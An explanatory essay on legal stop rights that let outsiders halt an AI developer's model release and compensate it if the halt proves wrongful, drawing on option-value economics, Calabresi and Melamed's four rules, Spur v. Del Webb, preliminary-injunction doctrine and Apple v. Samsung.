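# Letting outsiders halt an AI developer and pay if they were wrong

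## What a stop right with later compensation is

A stop right is a legal power to suspend another party's activity before a final decision on whether it is lawful or dangerous. For example, a court can block a product launch during a patent case, and a creditor can hold a ship in port. In many of these regimes, the halting party owes the halted party damages if the halt proves unjustified. No AI law works this way yet. The argument for trying it starts from the difference between wrongly halting an activity and wrongly letting it continue, which the release of a model's weights illustrates.

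Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model on Friday. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn inputs into outputs, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, change it and pass it on. A university laboratory has tested a preview and believes the model would help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen once someone removed its safeguards. The developer has run its own tests and disagrees, and nobody can settle the question by Friday. If the developer publishes and the laboratory was right, the developer cannot undo the release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or rehosted. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such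 releases one-directional, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later but cannot reverse that decision.

An outsider with the power to stop a release could err by allowing a harmful one or by blocking a harmless one. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds the same two errors with a very simple stop mechanism, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly is the opposite error, and it can injure riders who were in no danger.

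Compensation is much better suited to the error of blocking a harmless release than to the error of allowing a harmful one. If the laboratory blocks a harmless release for three months, the developer loses sales, pays idle staff and perhaps misses a contract. An accountant could put a figure on most of these losses, and the laboratory, an insurer or the state could pay it. If nobody blocks a harmful release, the victims may be numerous, scattered and, in the worst case, dead. The developer may be judgment-proof (too poor to pay the damages it owes), and the released copies continue to circulate after the judgment. A legal system that cannot tell in time whether a release is harmful therefore has some reason to lean towards blocking it, since somebody can pay the developer if the block proves wrong.

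Delay can also be irreparable, which weakens that reason. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, people do not get the oil when they otherwise would have. For an AI developer, the comparable loss is its lead over rivals. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so a halt of a few months can use up much of a developer's commercial advantage.

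Other losses fall on people outside the dispute. Tse and colleagues note that defenders run open-weight models on their own machines to look for software flaws and respond to break-ins, and a security fix does little for a company that attackers have already robbed. Perez says the Anthropic models that the US government halted in June 2026 were valuable to drug developers as well as cyber-defenders. Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted.

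Paying the developer does not help a patient whose treatment came late, so compensation cannot fully undo a halt. A halt is still easier to reverse than a release. Its losses mostly grow with its length, and someone can lift it the following week, whereas nobody can recall a released model soon after the first downloads. The length of a halt therefore matters nearly as much as the decision to impose it.

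### The value of waiting for information

An irreversible action here is one whose effects nobody can practically undo. Sunstein separates two ideas about such actions that people confuse. The first, from environmental economics, is that when information is missing, it is worth paying something to keep choices open, which is a reason to halt now. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some goods differ in kind from anything money buys, so a payment does not replace them. Sunstein's example is an extinct species, and a human life is another. If a halt would protect goods like these, there is reason to doubt that damages paid later can substitute for it.

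Economists formalized the first idea in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development, such as clearing wild land, when nobody yet knows what the land is worth intact. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent, and they called the benefit of this restriction quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD cost-benefit manual, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

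In the case of Friday's release, suppose publishing the model brings a benefit of 100 if it is harmless and a net loss of 700 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is one in ten. Three months of tests would reveal whether it is, but the delay would cause a loss of 10.

Publish now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 700 = 20

Halt, test, and publish only if harmless: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 10 = 80

An analyst who compared only publishing now (20) with never publishing (0) would approve the release. If waiting is also an option, halting is worth 60 more than publishing now, even though the tests will show in nine cases out of ten that the model was harmless.

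Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general result. Publishing has a net value P, which is uncertain today, and holding back is worth zero. Someone who decides after learning P can expect E[max(P, 0)], the average value of the best choice in each case. Someone who has to decide today can expect only max(E[P], 0), the value of the single choice that is best on average. The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the value of waiting, before subtracting any losses from the delay. In the illustration it is 90 − 20 = 70. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, so a decision-maker who cared only about averages would also wait.

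The argument holds only if the tests teach somebody something and the losses from delay are less than 70. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance will remain. In the example, a halt without tests would lead to the same gamble three months later, worth 20 minus the 10 lost to the delay. Someone who thinks the lost lead and the late treatments add up to 100 should oppose the halt by the same arithmetic. Climate policy involves a similar tradeoff, since waiting for better science avoids spending that could not be recovered, but irreversible warming continues in the meantime.

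It is unclear how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes one of the few attempts to measure it, a study of Costa Rican forests. The study found that the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary disagreements about what the forest was worth. In disputes over AI releases, too, differing estimates of the danger are likely to matter more. The laboratory and the developer could agree on all the algebra and still disagree widely because one puts the danger at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

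### Property rules, liability rules and the four combinations

Nothing in that calculation settles who should be able to order the halt, or who should bear the 10. Most legal writing on the subject goes back to Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, who pulled apart two questions. The first is which side the law favours when two parties' interests conflict; they call the favoured position an entitlement. The second is how the law protects it. A property rule forbids others to infringe the right without the holder's consent, so anyone who wants it must meet the holder's price. A liability rule allows others to infringe the right as long as they pay a sum that a court or a statute sets. (There is a further possibility, inalienability, under which the holder may not sell the right at all.)

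Either of two parties can hold the right, and it can be protected in either of two ways, which gives four rules. Calabresi and Melamed explained them with a polluter called Taney and a neighbour called Marshall.

| Rule | Polluter and neighbour | AI developer and outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neighbour's right, property rule | The polluter may not pollute unless the neighbour agrees. | The developer may not publish unless the outsider agrees. |
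| 2. Neighbour's right, liability rule | The polluter may pollute but must pay for the damage. | The developer may publish but must pay for the harm that follows. |
| 3. Polluter's right, property rule | The polluter may pollute; the neighbour can only pay for a voluntary stop. | The developer may publish; the outsider can only offer money for a delay. |
| 4. Polluter's right, liability rule | The neighbour may stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter. | The outsider may stop publication but must compensate the developer. |

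Rule 1 works when the polluter has only one neighbour to bargain with. With 10,000 neighbours, each has an incentive to hold out for more money, and the polluter may fail to buy them all out even if the pollution is worth more than the clean air. A published model could affect people anywhere, so giving each of them a veto would amount to a ban. Rule 2 is ordinary liability for harm, which has the problems already described when victims are dead or developers cannot pay. American AI statutes leave outsiders in roughly the position they would have under Rule 3. Perez found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation, although older and more general laws offer some ways to do so.

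Rule 4 was new. Lawyers had thought of nuisance cases in terms of the other three rules, and only the two-question scheme revealed the missing one. Under Rule 4, a court issues a paid injunction, which stops an activity on condition that the party who asked for the stop compensates the party stopped. The Arizona Supreme Court arrived at the same remedy at almost the same time in *Spur v. Del Webb*. Kennedy and Fisher (2006) remark in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* that the court had apparently not seen the article.

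Calabresi and Melamed imagined a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and blows its smoke over a rich part of town. Under Rule 4, the rich homeowners could force the factory to burn better coal but would have to pay for it, and the workers would keep their jobs. The rule is most attractive when nobody knows which side can avoid the harm more cheaply, because neighbours who have to pay for a stop will ask for one only if the smoke costs them more than the stop costs the factory.

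The two authors also pointed out that a court may find it cheaper to value the loss of the party who stops than the injuries of a crowd. This matters a good deal for AI. An estimate of what a three-month delay cost a company will be contentious, but it can be based on the company's accounts, customers and past launches. There are no comparable records for estimating the harm from a pathogen that does not exist yet.

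Courts seldom use Rule 4, and Calabresi and Melamed explained why. If only the neighbours who come forward have to pay, the rest get clean air for free, so each neighbour does best by waiting for another to act. If everyone who benefits has to pay, the court must work out how much each person gained and levy what amounts to a tax. This problem is about as bad as it can be with an AI halt, since the laboratory would pay for a benefit that it shares with the whole public.

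Valuation errors also cause problems. Krauss (1998), in *Property Rules v. Liability Rules*, gives an example under Rule 2. A factory could clean up for $100,000, and its pollution does $120,000 of damage, but the judge mistakenly sets damages at $90,000. The factory pays and keeps polluting, though cleaning up would have cost society less. Under Rule 4, the same kind of mistake would undervalue the polluter's loss instead. If a judge undervalues a developer's lost lead, outsiders pay too little to halt the developer.

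### A temporary version of Rule 4

A stop right with later compensation resembles Rule 4 in that an outsider can force the stop and any money goes to the developer. But Rule 4 applies once the law has decided that the polluter is entitled to pollute, so a neighbour who wants a permanent stop has to buy it, whether or not the smoke was harmful. The AI scheme suspends a release while someone finds out whether the developer is entitled to make it. Payment comes afterwards, and in many versions only if the halt was wrongful. In those versions, if tests show that the model is dangerous, the outsider owes nothing, because the developer had no right to release it. If the model is harmless, the developer had the right all along and is compensated as though Rule 4 had applied during the halt.

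The closest equivalent in everyday law is the preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party until trial. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that its main purpose is to preserve the court's options. A defendant who demolishes the disputed house before trial, or ships the disputed painting abroad, may leave the judge with nothing useful to order. Bray would therefore have judges look mainly at the losses from inaction, the losses from action and the prospect of learning more about both, the same quantities as in the arithmetic above. The strength of the plaintiff's legal claim matters only because it changes the probability of irreparable harm on either side. Bray also warns judges against trying to prevent every harm that might occur before trial.

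Brooks and Schwartz (2005) proposed something even closer to the whole scheme. The plaintiff decides whether to pursue the halt, and reimburses the defendant's costs of compliance if the defendant eventually wins. They reason that the defendant is a biased judge of its own conduct, while a plaintiff who will pay for a mistake has to consider the costs as well as the benefits. In Leubsdorf's summary, the plaintiff would need only some claim on the merits and a bond large enough to cover the defendant's damages. Leubsdorf replied in 2007, defending the older practice, in which the judge also weighs the strength of the claim and the irreparable injury that wrongly granting or refusing the order would cause.

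They differ on whether requiring payment can replace a judge's review of the merits. It could largely do so if the people with the best evidence of danger also had money. But in the Friday example, a rich competitor might pay for three months of delay because the time is worth more to it than the damages, while the laboratory might be unable to afford the bond. That is a reason to keep some check on the merits even when the halting party pays in full.

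### The five choices

Anyone who drafts a stop right has to answer five questions, and the regimes that already exist answer them in very different ways.

1. Who may halt? On an escalator it is anyone present. Other laws reserve the power for property owners, competitors, citizens' groups or governments, and some of them insist on a judge's order. Wide access brings in more people who may have noticed a danger, along with more who have a grudge or something to sell.

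2. On what showing? A signed statement may be enough, or the halting party may have to persuade a court that it will probably win at trial. Some orders issue ex parte, which means that the judge has heard only the side that asked. This saves time when the release is on Friday, and it makes mistakes more likely.

3. For how long? The value of waiting lasts only while somebody is learning something, so in principle a halt should end when the tests do. Existing AI rules offer little help here. Among forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

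4. What counts as a wrongful halt? It can mean a halt that was wrong in the outcome, one that was unreasonable when the halting party made it, or one made in bad faith. On the numbers above, a laboratory that answers for outcomes would pay nine times out of ten, for a halt that was worth making every time. One that answers only for bad faith would hardly ever pay, and neither would a careless rival.

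5. Who pays, and how much? The law may cap the sum at the amount of a bond posted in advance, leave it open-ended, or put it on the taxpayer. In the example the expected bill, if the halting party answers for outcomes, is nine-tenths of 10, or 9. That is cheap for a public that avoids an expected loss of 70. It is a poor bargain for a laboratory whose own share of the 70 is close to nothing.

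## A developer who had to pay for the halt it won: Spur v. Del Webb

The halting party in *Spur v. Del Webb*, a property developer, had a large private stake in the halt and enough money to pay for it. A cattle feedlot opened in 1956 on farmland about 15 miles west of Phoenix. By 1959, about 25 feedlots and dairies operated within seven miles of it, according to *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant For Costs Incurred* (Collins, 1973). That year the Del E. Webb Development Company bought 20,000 acres nearby to build a retirement town, Sun City, paying $750 an acre when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000. Spur Industries bought the feedlot in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 acres to 114, with room for 20,000 to 30,000 cattle. The town grew towards the feedlot, and Webb complained that the cattle operation made the town's southern lots impossible to sell.

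Webb first offered to buy the feedlot's land and pay for the move, but Spur refused, according to *Overview* (Meeker, 2025), a memoir by the man who ran Sun City for Webb. Local newspapers covered the dispute from the first lawsuits to its later stages, which were the subject of a News-Sun editorial, *Court picks defendants* (1973). In 1967 Webb sued for a permanent injunction, and 29 property owners sued for damages. In September 1970 the trial judge declared the feedlot a public nuisance and ordered Spur to close it in three stages, starting with the pens nearest the town. A month later Spur announced an alternative, a system of pipes around the pens that released an odour-neutralizing vapour. The system cost about $4,000 to install and $12,000 a year to run. Spur also appealed, and its lawyer put the possible loss from moving at nearly $2 million. The Arizona Supreme Court suspended the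 closure during the appeal, on condition that Spur post a bond.

In March 1972 the court unanimously upheld the closure and ordered Webb to compensate Spur. An Arizona statute classed any breeding place for flies in a populous area as a danger to public health, and Collins thinks the statute left the judges little choice about the injunction. They had more freedom over who should pay. They would have refused to help Webb if it had been the only one injured, because it had "come to the nuisance", meaning it had moved next to an existing one, but thousands of residents were suffering too. Spur would have had to bear the loss itself if it had set up on the outskirts of a growing city, but it had started in open country and had no reason to expect a city there. Webb could foresee the conflict and had profited from the cheap land.

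The judges were less clear about the amount. Collins points out that they first described it as a reasonable part of the cost of moving or closing, then as the damages that followed reasonably and directly from the injunction, which could be much larger. The amount also depends on the legal basis for payment. Webb's own gain might cap the bill if the aim was to prevent unjust enrichment, but Webb would owe the whole loss if it was reimbursing Spur for performing a duty on its behalf. Meeker recalls that Webb paid $1,224,000 for the move because taking the case to the US Supreme Court would have cost an estimated $1.5 million to $2 million.

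In 1973 the Arizona court also let Spur bring Webb into the residents' damages suits, so Webb might have to pay for some of the harm the feedlot had done before it closed.

### The cement plant that kept running

Two years before *Spur*, New York's highest court found in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* that a cement plant was a nuisance to nearby homeowners because of its dust. But the plant employed 300 people and represented an investment of $45 million, while the total harm to the homeowners was estimated at $185,000. The court let the plant keep operating and made the company pay damages. This is Rule 2 in Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, under which the polluter can continue if it pays. *Spur* is the standard example of Rule 4, under which the neighbour can make the polluter stop but has to compensate it.

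A paid injunction would not have closed the cement plant either. No homeowner would spend millions to avoid a share of $185,000 in harm. The plant would have kept running under both rules, and the homeowners would have been $185,000 worse off under Rule 4. When one side obviously has far more at stake, the choice between these rules mostly determines who bears the loss. The stakes must be closer, and the court unable to tell which side has more to lose, before the choice affects whether the activity stops.

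### What the payment reveals

Suppose a court knows that a feedlot would lose $1.2 million by closing. The builder of a nearby town would gain either $2 million or $0.7 million from the closure. The builder knows which, but the court thinks the two amounts are equally likely. Suppose also that the parties cannot strike a deal, as Webb and Spur could not. The table shows the builder's gain minus the feedlot's loss, in millions of dollars.

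| Rule | Builder gains 2.0 | Builder gains 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction without payment | Closes: +0.8 | Closes: −0.5 | +0.15 |
| Feedlot may stay if it pays average damages of 1.35 | Closes: +0.8 | Closes: −0.5 | +0.15 |
| No remedy | Stays: 0 | Stays: 0 | 0 |
| Paid injunction at 1.2 | Closes: +0.8 | Stays: 0 | +0.40 |

The paid injunction does best because the builder's decision to pay shows that closing the feedlot is worth more to the builder than the compensation, which the court could not find out on its own. A builder who would gain only $0.7 million will not pay $1.2 million. But the result depends on the amount the court sets. If compensation were $0.6 million, even that builder would pay to close the feedlot.

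A party that expects to pay for a halt also has a reason to look for a cheaper remedy. If Webb had known in 1970 that the move would cost it more than $1.2 million, it would have had good reason to find out whether the vapour pipes worked.

*Spur* is a poor test of this theory. The judges ordered the closure to protect public health, whether or not Webb thought it worth the money, and Webb learned only at the end that it had to pay. Its earlier offer to buy the feedlot is better evidence that it valued the closure above the price. But that offer reflected Webb's gain from selling houses, which included the residents' comfort only as far as buyers would pay for it. A payment for an AI halt would likewise reflect the halt's value to the payer, not to the public.

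### Who should hold the option

Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules versus Liability Rules*, analysed the same uncertainty from the polluter's side. Suppose a court can estimate the average harm from pollution but does not know a particular factory's cost of preventing it. If the parties cannot bargain, making the factory pay for the average harm works better than banning the pollution or allowing it for free, because the factory will clean up when that costs less than the damages. In the table, this rule did badly only because the uncertainty was about the builder's gain, which the feedlot did not know either.

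Ian Ayres, a Yale law professor, generalized the point by treating liability rules as options, in work he later collected in *Optional Law* (2005). Under Rule 4 the neighbour holds a call option, a right to buy the halt at a price the court sets. A put option is a right to sell. Levmore's *Unifying remedies* describes a proposal of this kind by Krier and Schwab, in which the polluter may choose to stop and then collect from the neighbour the damages the neighbour would have suffered. With the numbers above, the feedlot could close and collect $1.35 million. Its incentive to close would be the same as under ordinary damages, where it would pay $1.35 million if it stayed, but here the neighbour would pay the feedlot.

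The option should therefore usually go to the side whose stakes are harder for the court to measure. In an AI dispute, the harm from a release is harder to measure than the developer's losses, which favours giving the option to the outsider if the outsider has good information and a stake that roughly matches the public's.

Kaplow and Shavell favoured liability rules in some cases, but they thought property rules better for protecting possessions, partly because an owner who can be forced to sell at an average price may face one taker after another. A stop right open to everyone has a similar weakness. After one outsider has paid for a three-month halt, another could buy the next three months, and if the court sets the price too low, the developer loses money each time.

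They also disagreed with Ayres about bargaining. *Solomonic Bargaining* (Ayres and Talley, 1995) argued that liability rules can make parties more candid when they negotiate. An owner with complete control has a reason to exaggerate the property's value. If the other side can take it at a fixed price, the owner may end up either selling it or paying to keep it, so exaggerating can backfire. Kaplow and Shavell replied the same year that liability rules do not make bargaining easier in general. The dispute matters less for a release planned for Friday, because there may be no time to bargain.

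Levmore showed that courts have more remedies than the original four. For example, they can combine an injunction against part of an activity with damages for the rest. In an AI case, a court might forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but let it sell supervised access to the model, which would reduce both the losses from the halt and the compensation owed.

### Should victims have to pay to be safe?

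Many lawyers find Rule 4 unjust because it breaks what Levmore calls a sensible convention, that the law does not make people in the right pay when someone wrongs them. He replies that breaking the convention can be useful, because making claimants pay can discourage dishonest claims. A narrower reply, based on *Spur*, is that the company that had brought the residents there paid for the move, not the residents themselves.

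Neither reply helps a family that already lived beside the land when a factory arrived. Shmueli and Sinai (2015), in *Victim Pays Damages to Tortfeasor*, find a relevant rule in the Mishnah, an early compilation of Jewish law. Nobody may keep a tree within 25 cubits of a town. The owner must cut it down in either case, but the town pays only if the tree was there first. By that logic the public should owe nothing for stopping a dangerous AI release, since people were there before the model. A stop right that requires payment only for wrongful halts is consistent with this, at least if the test results are correct.

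Paying people to stop may also encourage them to threaten harm. Shmueli and Sinai warn that a polluter who expects full compensation has a reason to invest too much in the polluting business, which raises the cost of closing it. Spur expanded its feedlot from 35 acres of pens to 114 after Webb had bought the land for Sun City. The expansion made the feedlot more expensive to move, though there is no sign that Spur expanded to extract a payment.

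Courts can limit this incentive. The Arizona judges compensated a lawful business that had no warning a town would be built nearby, and they based the payment on its losses instead of Webb's gains. Under that rule, a developer that announced a fake release to get halted would have few real losses to claim. But a developer that invested heavily in a release it knew to be risky would still recover its money if nobody could prove the danger. Compensation might therefore weaken its reasons to build the model more safely.

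### Whether to pay before or after the halt

Webb could pay alone and recover some of the money through house prices. Large groups of victims seldom include anyone who can do this. Shmueli and Sinai describe a power line beside one author's home that, by some measurements, emitted radiation above healthy limits. They report evidence that cancer cases on the street had risen somewhat in recent years, especially among children. Several thousand residents could in principle afford the hundreds of thousands of dollars needed to move or bury the line, but many would not pay even $100 per household towards a lawsuit, each waiting for the others to pay.

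If residents have to pay first, the line stays where it is, so Shmueli and Sinai argue that courts should sometimes make the polluter stop first and collect the money later. The Talmud reached the same conclusion about the tree. The rabbis required the owner to cut it down before being paid, though he might reasonably have wanted the money first. They reasoned that a pot in the charge of two cooks is neither hot nor cold, meaning that the townspeople would each rely on someone else to pay and the tree would never come down.

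A polluter that has to stop before it is paid must finance the move itself, then collect from thousands of people who no longer have any reason to pay. A small company might go bankrupt while it waits, and investors who expect this may not build the factory at all. Shmueli and Sinai suggest adding interest and collection costs to the bill. A court could also make one rich beneficiary, such as an insurer or a state body, pay at once and recover shares from the rest.

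They would decide case by case whether the halt or the payment comes first. Urgent danger, many victims and an activity of little social value favour halting first. A single wealthy plaintiff and a useful business that might not survive the wait for compensation favour paying first, and they put *Spur* in this group. But the Arizona court upheld the closure and left the damages for a later hearing, which is closer to halting first.

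When a release is irreversible, the halt has to come before the payment. If the laboratory must collect the money first, the developer will publish on Friday while the laboratory is still collecting. The developer also needs some protection in case it is never paid.

### Why courts have rarely followed Spur

In 1973 Collins expected the remedy to spread. He thought courts could use it even where no statute required an injunction, and perhaps where the builder could not have foreseen the conflict. More than forty years later, Shmueli and Sinai presumed that no other court had ruled the same way in a similar case. They found the general idea widely used only in eminent domain, where the state takes private property and compensates the owner.

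The remedy is rarely used, partly because the Arizona judges confined it to cases where a builder foreseeably brings a population into a farming or industrial area and so makes it necessary to close a lawful business. Few disputes fit that description, and planning rules prevent many of them by keeping homes away from feedlots and factories. When a conflict does arise, a judge can usually grant an ordinary injunction, award damages or refuse relief to someone who came to the nuisance, without having to work out what many neighbours should pay.

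## American preliminary injunctions and the capped bond: Apple v. Samsung

A company that wants an American federal court to stop a rival before trial normally has to put up money at the start, whereas Webb learned only at the end of its lawsuit that it would have to pay Spur. The company asks for a preliminary injunction, and its money backs an injunction bond, from which the rival can collect if the injunction proves wrongful. To get the injunction, the company must also satisfy a judge on four points.

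### The four factors

The current test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships tips in its favour, and that the order would serve the public interest.

Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over its use of sonar in 14 training exercises off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. They argued that the Navy should have written a full environmental impact statement first. An appeals court calculated from the Navy's figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to the animals and disturb their behaviour 170,000 times. The Navy answered that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury. By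 the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Navy was contesting two restrictions, one of which required it to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship.

The lower courts had held that plaintiffs with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The justices called that standard too lenient, because a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing. They then lifted both restrictions on a different ground, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the animals, even if that harm was likely. They did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

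The justices treated the two sides' predictions differently. The plaintiffs had to show that their harm was likely, but the Navy could rely on its officers' forecasts about restrictions it had never trained under. This was partly deference to military judgment, which an AI company could not expect. But the justices also observed that defendants have almost never operated under the restrictions a plaintiff requests, and any company could make that argument.

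Irreparable harm is harm that a payment after trial would not put right. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, describes several kinds. No plausible payment could make up for some losses, such as years of unjust imprisonment. Other losses could be compensated, but the defendant does not have the money or has put it where the court cannot collect it. Most harms that courts call irreparable are simply hard to value, and judges have often treated patent infringement this way. Judges could guess at the damages instead, but Lichtman thinks the guesses would run low, since courts demand specific proof of loss. Even if the guesses were right on average, they would be wrong in particular cases, and a company that expected to lose more than the average would spend too much on protecting itself.

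Deaths from a pathogen that someone made with a published AI model would be irreparable in all these ways. An outsider trying to stop the model's release could therefore easily show that the harm would be irreparable, but would have difficulty showing that the deaths were likely.

### The formula, and a small chance of disaster

*Winter* lists the factors but does not explain how to trade one against another. In 1978 Leubsdorf had argued that judges should minimize the expected irreparable harm from their own mistakes, and Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in a 1986 case. The judge grants the order if

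P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff suffers if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant suffers if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning and, without a preliminary injunction, would lose $30 million that no judgment could restore. The injunction would cost the defendant $15 million.

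No bond: 0.3 × 30 = 9, and 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so the judge refuses.

If a bond covers $10 million of the defendant's loss, the judge grants the order, because 0.3 × 30 = 9 is greater than 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

The bond changes the result because only irreparable losses count, and the defendant can recover $10 million from the bond if it wins. Bray makes the same point about the balance of hardships generally. A larger bond protects the defendant better and gives the judge less reason to refuse the order.

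P is the probability that the legal claim succeeds, so the chance of a disaster belongs in Hp. Suppose the university laboratory has an even chance of proving that Friday's release is unlawful. It also has good evidence of a 1% chance that the release will do $100 billion of damage, which makes Hp $1 billion on average. A halt would cost the developer $50 million that it could not recover. Multiplying each side's harm by 50% gives $500 million against $25 million, so the formula favours the halt by a factor of 20.

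Under *Winter*, the judge would refuse the injunction. A 1% chance of harm is not likely harm, so the laboratory fails the second factor and the judge never weighs the size of the disaster. The judge would also refuse a plaintiff who was certain to lose $100 billion but had only a 1% chance of winning the case. That plaintiff easily passes the formula but fails the first factor.

Courts have good reason to require that harm be likely, because otherwise a plaintiff could win by naming a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $100 million, which would still be enough to halt the release in this example, and no judge can tell from expert testimony whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. But the requirement also excludes cases with much better evidence. In the earlier illustration, halting the release for tests was worth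 60 more than publishing at once, but a request to halt it would fail because the release had only a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous.

Some appeals courts still accept a weaker legal claim when the hardships strongly favour the plaintiff, but that does not help when the harm itself is improbable. *Winter* may offer a way around this problem, because the justices thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting a new type of activity with completely unknown effects. They tied this point to the environmental statute in the case, which requires federal agencies to study the consequences of major actions in advance, so ignorance of those consequences is part of the harm the statute is meant to prevent. A plaintiff suing a private AI developer would need a comparable statute to use this argument.

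Douglas Laycock, an authority on legal remedies whom Bray quotes, objects to the formula for another reason. He argues that its quantities are not single numbers even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments with its own probabilities. Judges can tell strong claims from weak ones and severe harm from mild, but they cannot do the multiplication. On that view, the formula is useful for showing how the factors relate, but the laboratory's figure of 1% would carry little weight in court.

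### How the bond limits recovery

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs*, allows a judge to issue a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff gives security. The judge sets an amount that seems proper to cover the costs and damages of a party later found to have been wrongfully restrained. Most federal courts call an order wrongful if the defendant had the right all along to do what the order forbade. A plaintiff can therefore be liable even if its request was reasonable at the time.

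Liability of this kind is unusual. As *Remedies for Wrongfully-issued Preliminary Injunctions* explains, a party that wins a judgment and loses on appeal normally has to return what it received but does not pay for other harm the judgment caused. Preliminary injunctions are an exception because everyone knows they may turn out to be wrong when the judge issues them.

The bond also limits what a wrongly restrained defendant can recover. In *W. R. Grace v. Local 759* (1983), the Supreme Court wrote that a party injured by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages if there was no bond. In *Coyne-Delany v. Capital Development Board* (1983), the Seventh Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Posner, that such a defendant should normally recover its proven losses, but only up to the amount of the bond. The plaintiff's good faith alone did not excuse it from paying.

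The judge therefore caps the plaintiff's liability for a mistaken halt at the beginning of the case, when nobody knows much about the losses. If the bond is $10 million and the halt does $40 million of damage, the defendant bears the other $30 million. But a cap also makes plaintiffs more likely to come forward, because they know the most they can lose. English courts usually require an uncapped promise to pay instead. Bray notes that American judges can ask for the same kind of promise, and that they often ignore the bond requirement altogether. They waive it most readily for public-interest plaintiffs. Robertson's *Preserving Preliminary Relief* defends this practice in suits against the government.

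### Fourteen weeks without the Galaxy Tab

Apple sued Samsung in 2011 over the design and features of its phones and tablets. It asked for a preliminary injunction against the Galaxy Tab 10.1 based on its D'889 patent, which covered the shape of a tablet. Judge Lucy Koh held a hearing in October 2011 and refused the injunction in December. In May 2012 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled that Samsung had not raised a substantial question about the patent's validity. This settled the first two *Winter* factors in Apple's favour, so Koh only had to weigh the hardships and the public interest.

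On June 26, 2012, Judge Koh banned sales of Samsung's tablet (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2012). She cancelled a hearing due three days later because she had already found that Apple was suffering irreparable harm and saw no reason for further delay. She made Apple post a $2.6 million bond in case the order proved wrongful (JURIST, *Apple wins preliminary injunction against Samsung tablet*, 2012).

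The case went to trial that summer. On August 24 the jury found for Apple on much of it, but decided that the Galaxy Tab 10.1 did not infringe D'889. Two days later Samsung asked the district court to lift the ban and to keep the bond until Samsung's losses were calculated.

Koh could not lift the ban immediately because Samsung's appeal had left her without jurisdiction over it. She announced that Samsung's request to lift it raised a substantial issue, and the Federal Circuit sent the question back to her. According to the law firm Jeffer Mangels (2012), Apple then objected that the request was premature because motions still pending after the trial might entitle Apple to a permanent ban. Koh replied, as quoted by AppleInsider, that a permanent ban would apply only to future sales and that the public had no interest in keeping a non-infringing product off the market. She ended the ban on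 October 1. It had lasted about fourteen weeks, more than five of them after the jury had rejected its only legal basis.

Samsung could now claim its proven losses up to $2.6 million. Gurrieri (2014), in *Samsung Drops Bid For $2M Apple Bond Payment*, reported that it asked for just over $2 million and dropped the claim in August 2014. The ceiling probably made little difference, because the tablet had been on sale for a year when the ban began and Samsung was already selling its successor. A fourteen-week ban could do much more damage to an AI developer whose model leads its rivals by less than a year, and a bond set by the standards of an ageing tablet would leave most of that loss uncovered.

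A few days after the tablet order, in a second case, Koh halted sales of the Galaxy Nexus, a recent Samsung phone. Apple posted the required bond of about $96 million, some 37 times the tablet bond. The Federal Circuit suspended the injunction within about a week and reversed it in October, partly because Apple had not shown that the patented feature was what made people buy the phone. Koh formally ended the injunction in February 2013. Her *Order Dissolving Injunction and to Submit Statement as to Release of Bond* required the companies to report on what should happen to the bond.

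Neither bond deterred Apple, although it lost both injunctions. The university laboratory might not have been able to post even the smaller bond.

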